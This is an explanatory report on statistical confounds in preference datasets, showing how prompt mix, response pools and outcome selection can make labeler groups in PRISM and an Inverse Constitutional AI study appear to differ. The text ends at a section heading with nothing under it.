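# Confounds in attributing preference differences to labelers rather than to prompts

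## How a difference between labelers can come from the prompts

A preference label records which of two AI responses to the same prompt a labeler judged better. The prompt and its two responses make up a preference pair. The labeler can be a paid annotator, a chatbot user, or a language model working as an AI judge. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors talk with two models and vote for one, over 90,000 users had cast around 240,000 votes by January 2024, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024). Developers use such labels to rank models and to train reward models, which predict the response labelers would choose and are used to guide a chatbot's later training.

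Preference labels can be evidence about the people who gave them. Annotators weigh accuracy, conciseness, empathy and tone differently, and *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) argues that these differences express a real diversity of values rather than error. To describe what a group values, a researcher may extract principles from its labels by looking for plain-language rules, such as "prefer the more concise response", that agree with the group's choices more often than not. If the rules that fit one group don't fit another, the two groups seem to want different things from an AI, but this inference requires both groups to have judged comparable material under comparable conditions. Often they haven't, because labelers wrote their own prompts, saw responses from different models, or worked under different instructions.

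### Three distributions behind one label

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, write the process that generates a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

Pr(p) · Pr(rA, rB | p) · Pr(y | rA, rB, p)

Here p is the prompt, rA and rB are the two responses, and y is the label. The prompt distribution, Pr(p), is how often each prompt appears, which depends on who writes the prompts and what they were thinking about at the time. The response distribution, Pr(rA, rB | p), is how often each pair of responses appears for a given prompt, which depends on the models that generated them and the sampling settings. The label distribution, Pr(y | rA, rB, p), is how likely the labeler is to pick rA after seeing the prompt and both responses.

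Only the label distribution describes the labeler. But a summary over a whole dataset, such as "this group chose the longer response 64% of the time", averages the labeler's choices over the dataset's prompts and responses, so it also depends on how those are distributed.

Movva and colleagues found an example in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values. With length held constant, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. An extracted principle such as "avoid talk of sustainability" would describe those labels accurately but would probably misdescribe the annotators, 75% of whom placed themselves in the political center or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability had little to do with the prompts, which is a simpler explanation than a dislike of sustainability. Political self-description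 is only indirect evidence about environmental concern, however, and a firmer test would give the same annotators prompts to which sustainability is relevant.

### An 18-point gap without a difference in taste

In an invented example, a company has a morning group and an evening group of labelers. In both groups, labelers choose the longer response in 70% of pairs where the prompt asks for advice and in 40% of pairs where the prompt is a factual look-up. The groups differ only in their prompt mix, meaning the shares of topics and tasks among the prompts they labeled.

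| | Morning group | Evening group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of advice prompts | 80% | 20% |
| Share of factual look-ups | 20% | 80% |
| Chose the longer response, advice | 70% | 70% |
| Chose the longer response, look-ups | 40% | 40% |
| Chose the longer response, overall | 64% | 46% |

The morning group's overall rate is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%. The evening group's is 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 40% = 46%. The rates differ by 18 points and fall on either side of 50%, so a researcher who extracted principles from the pooled labels could report that one group prefers longer responses and the other prefers shorter ones. Yet any two labelers from these groups would choose the longer response at the same rate if given the same kind of prompt.

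The example assumes that a trait can make a response more likely to win on one kind of prompt and less likely to win on another, and there is evidence for this. *VibeCheck* (2024) analyzed Chatbot Arena votes comparing Llama-3-70b with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. Humor and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts and with losing on prompts about science, technology and mathematics. Logical rigor mattered most on the technical prompts and hardly at all on the writing ones. But the people who bring coding questions to the site may not be the people who ask it for stories, so differences between users could explain some of this result. *VibeCheck* treats the two sets of users as distinct groups and calls the evidence preliminary.

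Demographers met the same arithmetic long ago, when they compared death rates in populations of different ages. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to split a gap between two rates into a part due to composition and a part due to the rates within each category. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out the formula. For each kind of prompt, let wM and wE be the shares of that kind in the morning and evening groups' labels, and let qM and qE be the rates at which the groups chose the longer response. Summing over the kinds of prompt:

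composition part = Σ (wM − wE) · (qM + qE)/2

rate part = Σ (qM − qE) · (wM + wE)/2

In the example, the composition part is 0.6 × 70% − 0.6 × 40% = 18 points, and the rate part is zero. The calculation uses only the shares and the rates, so a researcher can do it from published summaries if they break the labels down by kind of prompt.

Prompt composition can also hide a difference between labelers. Suppose the evening group chose the longer response in 88% of advice pairs and 58% of look-ups, 18 points more than the morning group on each. Its overall rate would be 0.2 × 88% + 0.8 × 58% = 64%, the same as the morning group's, because the composition part (+18 points) and the rate part (−18 points) would cancel. Equal overall rates are therefore no better evidence of agreement than unequal rates are of disagreement.

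The rate part can also reflect differences in the prompts, because it contains everything that the chosen categories fail to capture. If the morning group's advice prompts were mostly medical and the evening group's were mostly about birthday presents, a difference on "advice" could come from this difference in prompts.

### The quantity of interest, and when the data can supply it

The labeler effect is the difference between two groups' choices on the same preference pairs under the same conditions. To make it a number, fix a set S of n preference pairs. Let M(i) be the probability that a member of the morning group chooses the longer response in pair i, and E(i) the same probability for the evening group. Then:

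labeler effect over S = (1/n) · Σ [M(i) − E(i)], summed over the n pairs in S

The composition effect is the part of a difference between groups that arises because they labeled different prompts or responses. Holding S fixed removes this effect, because both groups' probabilities then refer to the same pairs.

A report of a labeler effect has to name the set S, because the effect can change with the set. If two groups of labelers differ by 20 points on advice prompts and agree on look-ups, the effect is 16 points over a set that is 80% advice and 4 points over one that is 20% advice. An average near zero may also hide opposite differences on different pairs, so the rates for each kind of prompt should be checked separately.

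Labeler effects do exist. The MultiPref dataset has labels from experts and crowd workers on the same items. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) found that the two groups' verdicts differed on 23.6% of the 2,885 items on which each group was internally unanimous. Length also seems to matter more to some people than to others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), participants who more often asked for shorter responses in their other conversations gave length less weight when they rated responses. Requests made later in the same conversation, after its ratings, showed no detectable association with that conversation's length weight. This pattern suggests a lasting personal habit, though a person's prompts may also be similar across conversations.

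To estimate a labeler effect from existing data, a researcher needs overlap, meaning that both groups labeled every kind of prompt and response in the comparison. Suppose the evening group had labeled only look-ups. Its rate on look-ups would be 40%, but its rate on advice could be anything from 0% to 100%. Over a set made up half of advice and half of look-ups, the morning group's rate is 55%, and the evening group's could be anywhere from 20% to 70%. The labeler effect could then be as large as 35 points in one direction or 15 in the other, and more look-up labels from the evening group would not narrow that range.

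Epidemiologists call the same condition positivity. In *Positivity*, Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022) illustrate it with a table of patients in which one category contains 15 treated people and no untreated ones, so the average outcome without treatment can't be calculated from the data for that category. They separate two causes of such an empty cell. It may be structural, as when a group that speaks no Portuguese never writes a Portuguese prompt, or it may be due to chance in a small sample. More data can fill a chance gap but not a structural one, and the table looks the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside knowledge. One remedy is to narrow the question, here to look-ups alone, which gives a sound answer about a smaller set of prompts. Another, suited to chance gaps, is to use a statistical model to estimate the empty cell from the filled ones, though the estimate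 is reliable only if the model's assumptions are sound.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested such extrapolation by simulation on HH-RLHF, a 2022 dataset with one subset of pairs judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. They added synthetic labels so that each pair had a verdict under both objectives, then trained three designs of reward model while varying how closely a simulated labeler's objective matched the type of prompt. When each objective occurred only with its own prompts, all three designs scored just below 55% on the combinations missing from training, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose as the training data mixed objectives and prompts more evenly, and a design that discouraged the model from relying on the prompt type did better than the plain one. Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, which makes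 this a hard case, and groups with milder differences might be easier to predict.

Broad prompt categories can contain prompts as different as medical questions and questions about birthday presents, while narrow categories are more likely to have no labels from one of the groups. Adjusting for prompt type requires overlap, meaning that either group could have labeled each kind of prompt. *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that this condition becomes more restrictive as the number of characteristics under adjustment grows. Researchers can count how many labels each group has in each category, and these counts are often enough to reveal a problem. Where overlap holds, reweighting can make the two groups' prompt mixes similar. A matched design, in which both groups judge the same pairs, guarantees overlap.

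### Four sources of confounding

A comparison between groups of labelers is confounded when something other than their preferences differs between the groups and also affects the labels. In preference data, this could be the prompts, the response pool, the task and its instructions, or the interface.

Different prompts are the most familiar reason that labelers with the same tastes can appear to differ. Suppose one group asks for bread recipes and another asks for tax thresholds. Both groups like numbered steps in a recipe and a single figure for a threshold, but pooling the labels across prompts makes the first group look fond of lists. The problem is worse when labelers write their own prompts, because a labeler's traits can then affect both the question and the choice of response. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who are more likely than lay users to ask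 about niche topics, which produces jargon-filled responses, and also more likely to prefer such detail. Assigning prompts at random breaks the link between the labeler and the question, so that any real difference in taste can be observed.

The response pool is the set of models and sampling settings that produced the responses. Suppose two groups get identical prompts about medicines, but one group always sees two refusals while the other sees a refusal and an answer. Only the second group can show a dislike of refusals, however strongly the first group dislikes them. For this reason, Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences, the features that vary between the two responses in a dataset's pairs, from expressed preferences, the features that predict the label. They compare Community Alignment with PRISM, a dataset whose annotators received the same instruction to hold conversations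 about values. PRISM drew its responses from 21 models, and its pairs differ in style, tone and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had a single model write four responses with diverse values, and its pairs differ more in topic and content.

Task and instructions change what the labeler is trying to do. The same labeler may pick a full account of how two cleaning products react when asked which response is more helpful, but a short warning when asked which is safer. How the guidelines define a single word can also change the ratings. Under the *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) guidelines, annotators rate verbosity relative to the length the prompt calls for, so they could rate a 300-word response as verbose after a look-up question and as brief after a request for an essay. Labelers without that rule might judge verbosity by word count alone.

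Differences in the interface can also look like differences between labelers, and they are easy to overlook. Suppose one group reads the two responses side by side on a monitor, while another reads them on a phone, where the second response starts below the edge of the screen. If the phone users choose the first response more often, the reason may be that they have to scroll to reach the second. Xu and colleagues class labels that result from misread instructions or technical faults in the interface as errors, separate from genuine disagreement. They add that pairwise comparison tends to favor assertive responses, which can obscure finer differences of judgment.

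Instructions and interface affect the label distribution, which strictly speaking describes a labeler under particular working conditions. Balancing the prompts and responses cannot remove their influence. If everyone in one group used a phone and everyone in the other used a monitor, a difference between the groups could come from the labelers or from the devices, even if both groups labeled identical pairs.

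## PRISM: people from many countries who wrote their own prompts

PRISM's design avoids several of these problems. Every participant used a laptop or desktop computer, worked in the same interface, read the same instructions, and received responses from randomly chosen models. But participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset shows how much free choice of prompts alone can make it unclear whether preference differences come from the labelers.

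For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. All filled in a survey about themselves and how they wanted AI to behave. Between 22 November and 22 December 2023, 1,396 of them then talked with language models from a pool of 21. Newer models have since replaced these, so the rankings below are useful as evidence about measurement but not about current systems.

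Kirk and colleagues asked each participant for six conversations, two of each of three types. An unguided conversation could be about anything. A values-guided conversation had to be about something important to the participant, and a controversy-guided conversation had to be about something on which people in their "community, culture or country" would disagree. Participants chose the topic and the wording within those limits. Not everyone kept to the quota, and PRISM contains 3,113 unguided, 2,460 values-guided and 2,438 controversy-guided conversations, or 8,011 in all.

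Up to four randomly chosen models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a hidden score from 1 to 100, and then continued the conversation with the highest-rated model. On average, each participant saw responses from about 14 of the 21 models. Because the models were chosen at random, two groups that sent the same prompts would have rated responses from the same pool. But the groups sent different prompts, so the responses they rated differed too, whichever models wrote them.

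### Who asked about what

To learn whether different people start different discussions, Kirk and colleagues converted each opening prompt into a list of 768 numbers, arranged so that prompts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A clustering program then sorted 70% of the prompts into 22 topics, among them job search, recipes, abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. The other 30% fitted no cluster. For each topic t the researchers estimated a linear regression:

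Pr(prompt is about t) = constant + gender + age + birth region + ethnicity + religion + conversation type

Each term on the right stands for a set of coefficients, one per group. Each coefficient is the difference in probability between its group and a reference group (men, people aged 18 to 24, people born in the US, White people, or people without a religion), with the other characteristics held constant.

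Of the 638 coefficients for identity, 73 (11%) were significant at the 99% level, compared with the six or so (1%) expected by chance. The standard errors may be unreliable for very small groups, but the excess is too large to dismiss for that reason. Women and non-binary participants raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did. People over 55 asked more about elections and travel than the youngest group, and less about relationships and finding work. Black participants brought up climate change less than White participants did, and people from almost every other region asked about abortion less than people born in the US.

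Some of these coefficients are hard to assign to a single trait. Participants from the Middle East were much more likely to discuss the Israel–Palestine conflict, but 94% of them were from Israel and 57% gave their religion as Jewish. Nationality, religion and ethnicity overlap so heavily in this group that a regression can't separate their effects.

Identity explains little of any one person's choice of topic. The regressions accounted for 3% of the variance on average and 11% at most, even with conversation type included. The groups' prompt mixes can still differ, because a rare topic is hard to predict for an individual even when some groups raise it far more often than others. For example, gender and LGBTQ+ issues made up 20% of the prompts from non-binary participants and under 4% of all prompts. The composition effect depends on such differences in shares, which the variance explained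 measures poorly.

Asking people for a controversy changed what they talked about far more reliably than identity traits such as age or religion predicted it. Of the 682 coefficients, the 44 that were not for identity were for conversation type, and 37 of those were significant.

### Rankings by region

Kirk and colleagues next asked whether different people prefer different models. Using scores from the opening turn, they counted one model as beating another on the same prompt if its score was more than five points higher. Smaller gaps counted as ties. They then ranked the models using Pairwise Rank Centrality. In this method, a hypothetical community uses one model and is repeatedly offered another at random. Each time, it switches with a probability equal to the new model's share of wins against the current one. A model's ranking score is the long-run fraction of time the community spends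 using it.

The model rankings changed when the researchers restricted them to participants from one birth region. Compared with the overall rankings, mistral-7b, a small open model from the French company Mistral, rose seven places among participants from Africa, Meta's llama-7b fell seven places in Asia, and Google's palm-2 fell four in the US. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) later tried to extract principles from the choices of two such regional groups.

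Sampling noise is the first reason for caution. The researchers repeatedly drew random samples of participants, without regard to region, and reranked the models each time. With 100 people, the top ten models were nearly tied. The table gives the average amount of data at each sample size. The last column, added for this report, gives the standard error of one model's win rate against another if the two are evenly matched and the contests are independent.

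| Participants | Contests per pair of models | People rating each model | Standard error of one pair's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,246 | 168 | 791 | 4 points |
| 500 | 67 | 317 | 6 points |
| 100 | 14 | 63 | 13 points |
| 50 | 7 | 32 | 19 points |

PRISM has 60 participants born in Asia. Even if all of them entered the ranking, they would supply about eight contests per pair of models. A model's rank is more stable than a single pairing because it draws on contests with all 20 rivals, but those contests are not independent, since the same few people supply them. Africa has 118 participants, but 91 of them were born in South Africa, so the sample mostly represents one country. The US result rests on a much larger sample of 338 participants.

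The published shifts are also extremes, because the researchers marked, for each model, the subsamples in which it rose and fell furthest. With 21 models and nine main regions, some large shifts would appear even if every region had the same tastes. The right comparison for a seven-place fall among 60 people from Asia is the largest falls in random samples of 60 people from all regions, which would probably be large too, judging by the random samples of 50 and 100.

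Even a shift that survived this test might not reflect a difference in taste. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that group differences in preferences between models are confounded, because topics vary between groups and models vary in how well they handle topics. In their hypothetical example, men ask more questions about aliens and GPT-4 answers those questions poorly, so men seem to dislike GPT-4.

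In PRISM, the open model zephyr-7b ranked high in controversy-guided conversations and poorly in unguided ones, while Anthropic's claude-2 showed the reverse. Refusals may be part of the reason. Across all opening responses, those containing a stock refusal phrase scored about nine points lower than others with the same length and formatting. If controversial questions draw more refusals from some models than from others, a group that asks more of these questions will rate those models lower, even if it is as tolerant of refusals as other groups. This is a conjecture, since the regression behind the nine-point estimate explained only 6% of the variance in scores and did not separate topics.

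There is a simple limit on how much a difference in topics can do. Suppose two groups choose alike on every topic. Let d be the share of one group's prompts that would have to change topic to reproduce the other group's mix, and let r be the gap between a model's win rates on its best and worst topics. Then:

composition effect ≤ d × r

If a fifth of the prompts would have to change and the model's win rate ranges from 35% to 65% depending on the topic, the effect on its win rate is at most 6 points. That is modest, but it could move a model several places in the middle of PRISM's ranking, where the models are close enough that a different tie threshold or ranking formula reorders them.

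### What the controls hold constant

Kirk and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence against the worry about topics. The first is a balanced subset, which they used for the regional rankings. They kept participants who had held at least one conversation of each of the three types, then trimmed the data so that each person contributed equal numbers of each type. This left 1,246 people and 6,669 conversations.

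Balancing conversation types matters because zephyr-7b and claude-2 fared so differently across them. In the balanced subset, no region can lower a model's rank merely by holding more controversial conversations. But the subset doesn't equalize topics within a type. One participant discusses abortion and another the war in Gaza, and the instruction to pick something contentious in one's own country encourages such differences. The topic regressions confirm that topics still differ within a type, because 73 identity coefficients were significant even with conversation type held constant.

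Second, people from different backgrounds often asked nearly the same thing. The researchers grouped opening prompts with very similar meanings into neighborhoods and kept only those with prompts from at least two people. They found 273 neighborhoods with an average of 3.8 prompts each, which implies about 1,030 prompts, or 13% of the dataset. (The paper's table gives 3.4%, but that is the number of neighborhoods divided by the number of prompts.) In 84% of the neighborhoods, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as diverse as a random sample of the same size, within the margin of error.

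This is weaker support than it sounds, because two or three people can hardly be detectably less diverse than chance, so most small neighborhoods were bound to pass the test. Some of the larger ones included people from different countries, such as those on abortion and on Israel and Palestine. In others, the prompts came mainly from one group. White participants in the US wrote most of the prompts about gun laws, and White participants in the UK wrote those about Scottish independence and Brexit. About 87% of prompts also lie outside any neighborhood, so shared topics account for a small part of the prompts behind the rankings.

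The researchers then looked for what they call field sites, where both the prompt and the response were nearly the same. Their strictest definition of similarity gave 124 sites, with an average of 2.8 participants each. The gap between the highest and lowest score at a site averaged 36 points out of 100. In 40 cases, at least two people rated exactly the same response to exactly the same prompt, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. When one person received identical responses from two models, the two scores differed by about 6 points, though that person usually had both responses on the screen at once. At one site, three people asked whether God exists, received the single word "yes", and scored it 71, 17 and 17.

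So people do disagree about identical text, and by more than an unsteady hand on the slider would explain. The field sites still fall short of what the regional rankings need, for several reasons:

- They compare individuals. Nobody tested whether participants from Africa and from Europe scored the same text differently, and 40 exact matches, 26 of them with only two raters, would be too few to try.
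- They fix one response, while a preference pair has two. Each person scored the response alongside up to three others, which differed from person to person, and a dull greeting looks better next to a refusal than next to a joke.
- Some people use the slider more generously than others. Two participants could agree on which of two responses is better and still score one of them 30 points apart.
- Many of the matches are greetings. The three largest groups of near-identical prompts consist of "Hello", "Hello, how are you" and "Hi", with 115 prompts between them.

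The third check compares men's and women's scores within topics. For every combination of topic and model, Kirk and colleagues subtracted women's average score from men's. A difference that persists within a topic can't come from one sex asking about that topic more often, though it could still come from men and women asking different questions within a broad topic.

The check divides the data into 462 cells, one for each combination of 22 topics and 21 models, and the researchers warn that many cells contain few participants. In the smallest topic, general discussions of war, each model received about 15 ratings from men and women combined. The check also covers only gender, the characteristic that divides the sample most evenly, while the striking differences in rank were between regions. Repeating it for participants from Asia would leave about two ratings per cell. That is almost none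 of the overlap that a fair comparison requires, and no reanalysis of PRISM can restore it. The regional shifts may reflect tastes, topics or noise, and the controls cannot show how much each contributes.

### Confounder or part of what a group values

PRISM's last experiment has the same ambiguity. It tests what happens when one group chooses a model for everybody. Kirk and colleagues drew samples such as 100 American men, used each sample's ratings to pick its favorite model, and measured how well the rest of the US participants had rated that model. Models chosen by men alone tended to leave the wider US sample worse off than models chosen by a representative sample of the same size. In an appendix, Kirk and colleagues give two possible mechanisms. The groups may have different preferences within a given type of conversation, or they may have different conversations and so favor models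 that are good at those. They write that the experiment cannot disentangle the two.

Letting participants write their own prompts is a defect if one sees the prompt as a nuisance. A researcher who wants to know how people judge responses should then hold the prompt fixed, just as an examiner comparing two markers gives them the same essays. Kirk and colleagues list the free choice of prompt among the dataset's limitations and say it makes the mechanisms behind preference differences hard to identify.

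On the other view, people's choice of prompts is part of what should be measured. People who chose religion or immigration when asked to talk about something that represents their values revealed something about what matters to them. Having everyone rate responses to the same 50 questions would discard that information and might replace it with the concerns of whoever wrote the questions. PRISM let people write their own prompts partly for this reason, as its creators wanted a natural setting and wanted to see how varied people's conversations would be.

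Later studies that use PRISM have mostly not separated the effects of labelers from those of prompts. *MixDPO* (2026), which proposes a method for training models on varied preferences, attributes the variety in its datasets both to the annotators and to the values that the prompts bring out. It treats PRISM's conversation types as subgroups alongside age, gender and education. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) uses PRISM conversations as cues from which a language model might infer a user's gender, age or ethnicity. It balances the sampled users' other characteristics but does not control for the topics of their conversations. This is defensible if topic is itself a marker of identity, but it means that a model that seems to react to a user's gender may be reacting to the topic.

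Topics are hard to read as values because they change easily. One sentence of instruction changed the topic mix more than any demographic trait did. The mix also depended partly on timing. The data come from the weeks before Christmas, during the second and third months of the war in Gaza, and both subjects have their own cluster. A group's prompts therefore reflect the news and the task it was set as well as its lasting concerns. Interest in a subject also doesn't show what kind of answer someone prefers, since a person who asks about abortion may want a frank reply or a cautious one.

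The disagreement becomes tractable once the question is stated exactly, because two different questions are in play. One is who is served well in actual use. The other is who judges the same text differently. For a group g, let w(g) be the share of its prompts that are of a given kind, and let q(g) be the rate at which it prefers model X to model Y on that kind. Summing over kinds of prompt:

how well X serves group g = Σ w(g) · q(g)

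how differently groups g and h judge = Σ w · [q(g) − q(h)]

The first formula uses the group's own prompt mix. The second gives the labeler effect, using the same mix, w, for both groups. The invented morning and evening groups, who chose the longer response 64% and 46% of the time, show how much the two formulas can differ. If X always gave the longer response, it would serve the morning group better than Y would and the evening group worse, even though the labeler effect between the groups is zero.

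A company choosing a default model for each country should use the first formula. Prompts are not a confounder for that purpose, and removing their influence would give the wrong answer. They are a confounder for a researcher who claims that one country prefers blunter or more deferential AI, so that researcher needs the second formula. The first formula's result is also less stable, because it changes whenever people start asking about something else. PRISM's regional rankings are poor evidence for the researcher's claim but reasonable, if noisy, evidence for the company's choice, at least for the mixture of conversations that PRISM's instructions produced.

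Sorting the data by prompt afterwards does not fully solve the problem, because people who chose the same prompt may not be typical of their groups. Suppose the religious participants who asked whether God exists were mostly those with doubts. Comparing them with non-religious people who asked the same thing would understate the difference between believers and non-believers at large. Kirk and colleagues note a similar self-selection of participants into their field sites. Assigning prompts avoids the bias from participants choosing their own. A study could use both kinds of prompts by asking each participant to rate responses to their own prompts and then to a common set.

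A follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), offers evidence on how much of the difference between people comes through in their prompts. The researchers brought back 530 of the original participants in 2025. They had trained one model on everyone's pooled PRISM ratings and another that also learned a short code for each person. Participants wrote a prompt and, without knowing which model was which, picked the best of four responses: one from each of these two models, one from the model before this training, and one from a model given a description of the participant. They chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time and the pooled one 28.5%, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. They chose the model without the extra training 22% of the time.

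Pooled ratings brought most of the benefit, and knowing the individual added little. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues suggest that a pooled model might suit different people because preferences can be "loosely partitioned by the prompts users ask", so a model that learns what suits each kind of question will partly fit the people who ask it. If so, much of the apparent variety between people in PRISM would come from differences in their questions. The result could also arise because six or so conversations are too few to learn a person's tastes from, or because people's tastes are similar. Each participant saw all four models answer the same prompt, which makes the comparison of models fair, but participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't all judge the same material.

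PRISM did put the same questions to everyone in its opening survey, where participants rated how far they agreed with statements such as that it is important for an AI to give factual and informative responses. They largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness were important, with averages between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were widely split on whether an AI should reflect their own values, with an average of 54. Different prompts can't explain that split, because participants took the survey before writing any prompts. But the survey answers correlated only weakly with the reasons participants later gave for preferring particular responses, so Kirk and colleagues could not use what people said they wanted as a stand-in for what they would choose.

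## Principles extracted for two regional groups in PRISM

If people's stated preferences predict their choices poorly, we can instead infer their preferences from the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* presents an algorithm for this, and one of its experiments tried to infer the preferences behind two of PRISM's regional rankings. For each group, it found principles that fit that group's labels but not the other's. But the researchers had chosen the labels in a way that would probably have produced this result even if the groups had the same preferences.

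### From labels to a list of principles

In constitutional AI, a training method, a language model gives feedback on responses by following a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse problem starts with the feedback and looks for the constitution. Formally, the task is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximizes:

agreement(p_o, p_M(c))

Here p_o stands for the original labels and p_M(c) for the labels that a language model M gives when told to follow c. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two match. The algorithm searches for a good constitution in five steps:

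1. Generate: a language model reads one preference pair at a time, sees which response won, and proposes rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice.
2. Cluster: the algorithm converts the proposed rules into lists of numbers and groups those with similar meanings.
3. Subsample: it keeps one rule from each cluster, picked at random, to remove near-duplicates.
4. Test: a language model rereads the pairs without the labels and says which response each rule would select, or that the rule doesn't apply. The algorithm compares these answers with the labels.
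5. Filter: it drops rules that don't help to predict the labels and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct answers minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

In step 4, the language model acts as a trait annotator and identifies which response shows a given trait more. To check the finished constitution, the researchers give it to an AI judge and count how many of the original labels the judge reproduces.

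The algorithm can recover the rules used to build a set of preference pairs. The researchers built 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs. An AI judge matched 38% of the labels without a constitution and 87% with an extracted one. When the researchers skipped steps 4 and 5 and picked rules at random from the clusters, agreement fell to 52%. The algorithm therefore depends on keeping whatever separates winning responses from losing ones. It cannot distinguish a difference caused by the labelers' tastes from one caused by how the pairs were assembled.

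The agreement figure also depends on how the judge interprets the list. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue that a flat list of principles is not yet a procedure for making decisions. If one principle favors detail and another favors brevity, for example, the list alone doesn't determine which takes priority.

### Thirty wins and eighty losses

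The group study covered two of PRISM's regional ranking shifts, Mistral-7b's rise in one region (Group A) and Llama-2-7b's fall in another (Group B). *Inverse Constitutional AI* doesn't name the regions, but the shifts match those Kirk and colleagues reported for Africa and Asia.

For Group A, the researchers built 30 pairs from cases in which a member preferred Mistral-7b, pairing its response with one of three rejected responses picked at random. For Group B, they took 80 pairs in which a member rejected Llama-2-7b in favor of another model. They ran the algorithm six times on each set and had an AI judge apply the resulting constitutions to both sets. The table gives the average agreement.

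| Labels | Own group's principles | No principles | Other group's principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (30 pairs) | 77% | 58% | 50% |
| Group B (80 pairs) | 61% | 57% | 38% |

Under all three of Group A's published constitutions, the judge should prefer a response that is concise and free of repetition. Group B's principles varied more but often favored more detailed descriptions or steps. *Inverse Constitutional AI* concludes that Group A "appears to strongly prefer" concise responses.

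Group B's principles fit its labels only weakly. They beat the judge without principles by about four percentage points, or three to four pairs out of 80, and in the worst of the six runs they did slightly worse than that judge. The researchers also did not split the data into training and test sets, so they scored each constitution on the same labels they had extracted it from. They considered this acceptable for explaining the data at hand, given how few labels they had. But some candidate rules will fit 30 labels by luck. If 100 unrelated rules each had a 50% chance of matching any given label, the best would match about 22 of the 30, or 73%.

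### Why the principles would differ anyway

A constitution with the single rule "choose Mistral-7b's response" would match all 30 of Group A's labels, whoever the labelers were, because the researchers kept only pairs that Mistral-7b had won. The algorithm's input doesn't show which model wrote each response, but a rule based on any feature that distinguishes Mistral-7b's writing from the other models' will approximate this one. Similarly, any feature that distinguishes Llama-2-7b's writing will help identify the losing response in Group B's pairs.

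This is selection on the outcome, which means choosing data by the value of the very thing one wants to explain. Suppose the candidate rule is "prefer the shorter response". On Group A's pairs its score is the share of Mistral-7b's wins in which Mistral-7b's response was the shorter one:

Pr(shorter | won) = Pr(shorter) · Pr(won | shorter) / Pr(won)

If the labelers don't care about length, Pr(won | shorter) equals Pr(won), and the score reduces to Pr(shorter), which depends on how the models write and contains no information about the group. If Mistral-7b gave the shorter response in 77% of its contests, the rule would score about 77% on its wins even if the labelers were indifferent to length.

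The rule can fit even when labelers prefer the opposite. In an invented example, every labeler in both groups chooses the longer response in 60% of pairs. Mistral-7b and Llama-2-7b have the same style, and each gives the shorter response in 80 of its 100 contests. Each model wins 32 contests with the shorter response and 12 with the longer one, but the researchers keep Mistral-7b's wins and Llama-2-7b's losses.

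| | Group A, Mistral-7b | Group B, Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Contests | 100 | 100 |
| Pairs kept | 44 wins | 56 losses |
| Shorter response won | 32 (73%) | 8 (14%) |
| Longer response won | 12 (27%) | 48 (86%) |

The algorithm would extract "prefer the shorter response" for Group A and "prefer the longer response" for Group B. Each rule would fail on the other group's pairs, even though the groups have identical tastes. The rules differ because a terse model wins in Group A's pairs, while a model that writes the same way loses in Group B's.

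This selection should therefore make principles fail to transfer even within a single group. Mistral-7b also lost 56 contests in Group A, and the longer response won 48 of them. Principles extracted from the contests Mistral-7b won in Group A would fail on the ones it lost there, but that failure would not show that the group's preferences conflict.

Whether this happened in PRISM depends on how the models wrote. Kirk and colleagues told all 21 models to keep their answers to around 50 words, but some didn't. The figure for the group study in *Inverse Constitutional AI* suggests that Group A prefers Mistral-7b for its conciseness. If Mistral-7b was concise, the example applies, and anyone's choices of it would tend to yield the same principle.

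It would also explain why Group A seems not to share the preference for longer responses seen in PRISM overall. Across 7,490 PRISM pairs, a rule favoring the overly lengthy response matched 58% of the labels to which it applied, and it applied to almost all of them. In Kirk and colleagues' regression, each extra 100 characters went with a score about 2.7 points higher. *Inverse Constitutional AI* notes Group A's difference from this pattern and counts it as evidence that the algorithm can detect patterns specific to a dataset. That may be right, but Group A's dataset consists of Mistral-7b's wins, and in the invented example such wins look like a preference for brevity even though the people favor length.

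The prompts also affected the extracted principles. Group B's published constitutions include preferences for responses that emphasize "freshness and deliciousness", suggest a discussion with an employer, or mention advanced technology. These rules evidently come from conversations about food, work and computers, so they may reflect what Group B's members asked about rather than how they judge responses.

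*Beyond Preferences* (2026), which extends the algorithm, illustrates how much principles can depend on the texts they are extracted from. It compares the reasons annotators gave for their choices in HelpSteer2, a dataset of rated responses, with the views PRISM participants wrote in the opening survey. Words related to tone appear in 3.6% of the HelpSteer2 reasons and 25.5% of the PRISM texts, while words related to directness are more common in HelpSteer2. The two sets of texts come from different people, who were also doing different tasks. Someone explaining a choice between two answers has less reason to mention fairness or tone than someone describing how an AI should behave.

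### Two users with 21 labels between them

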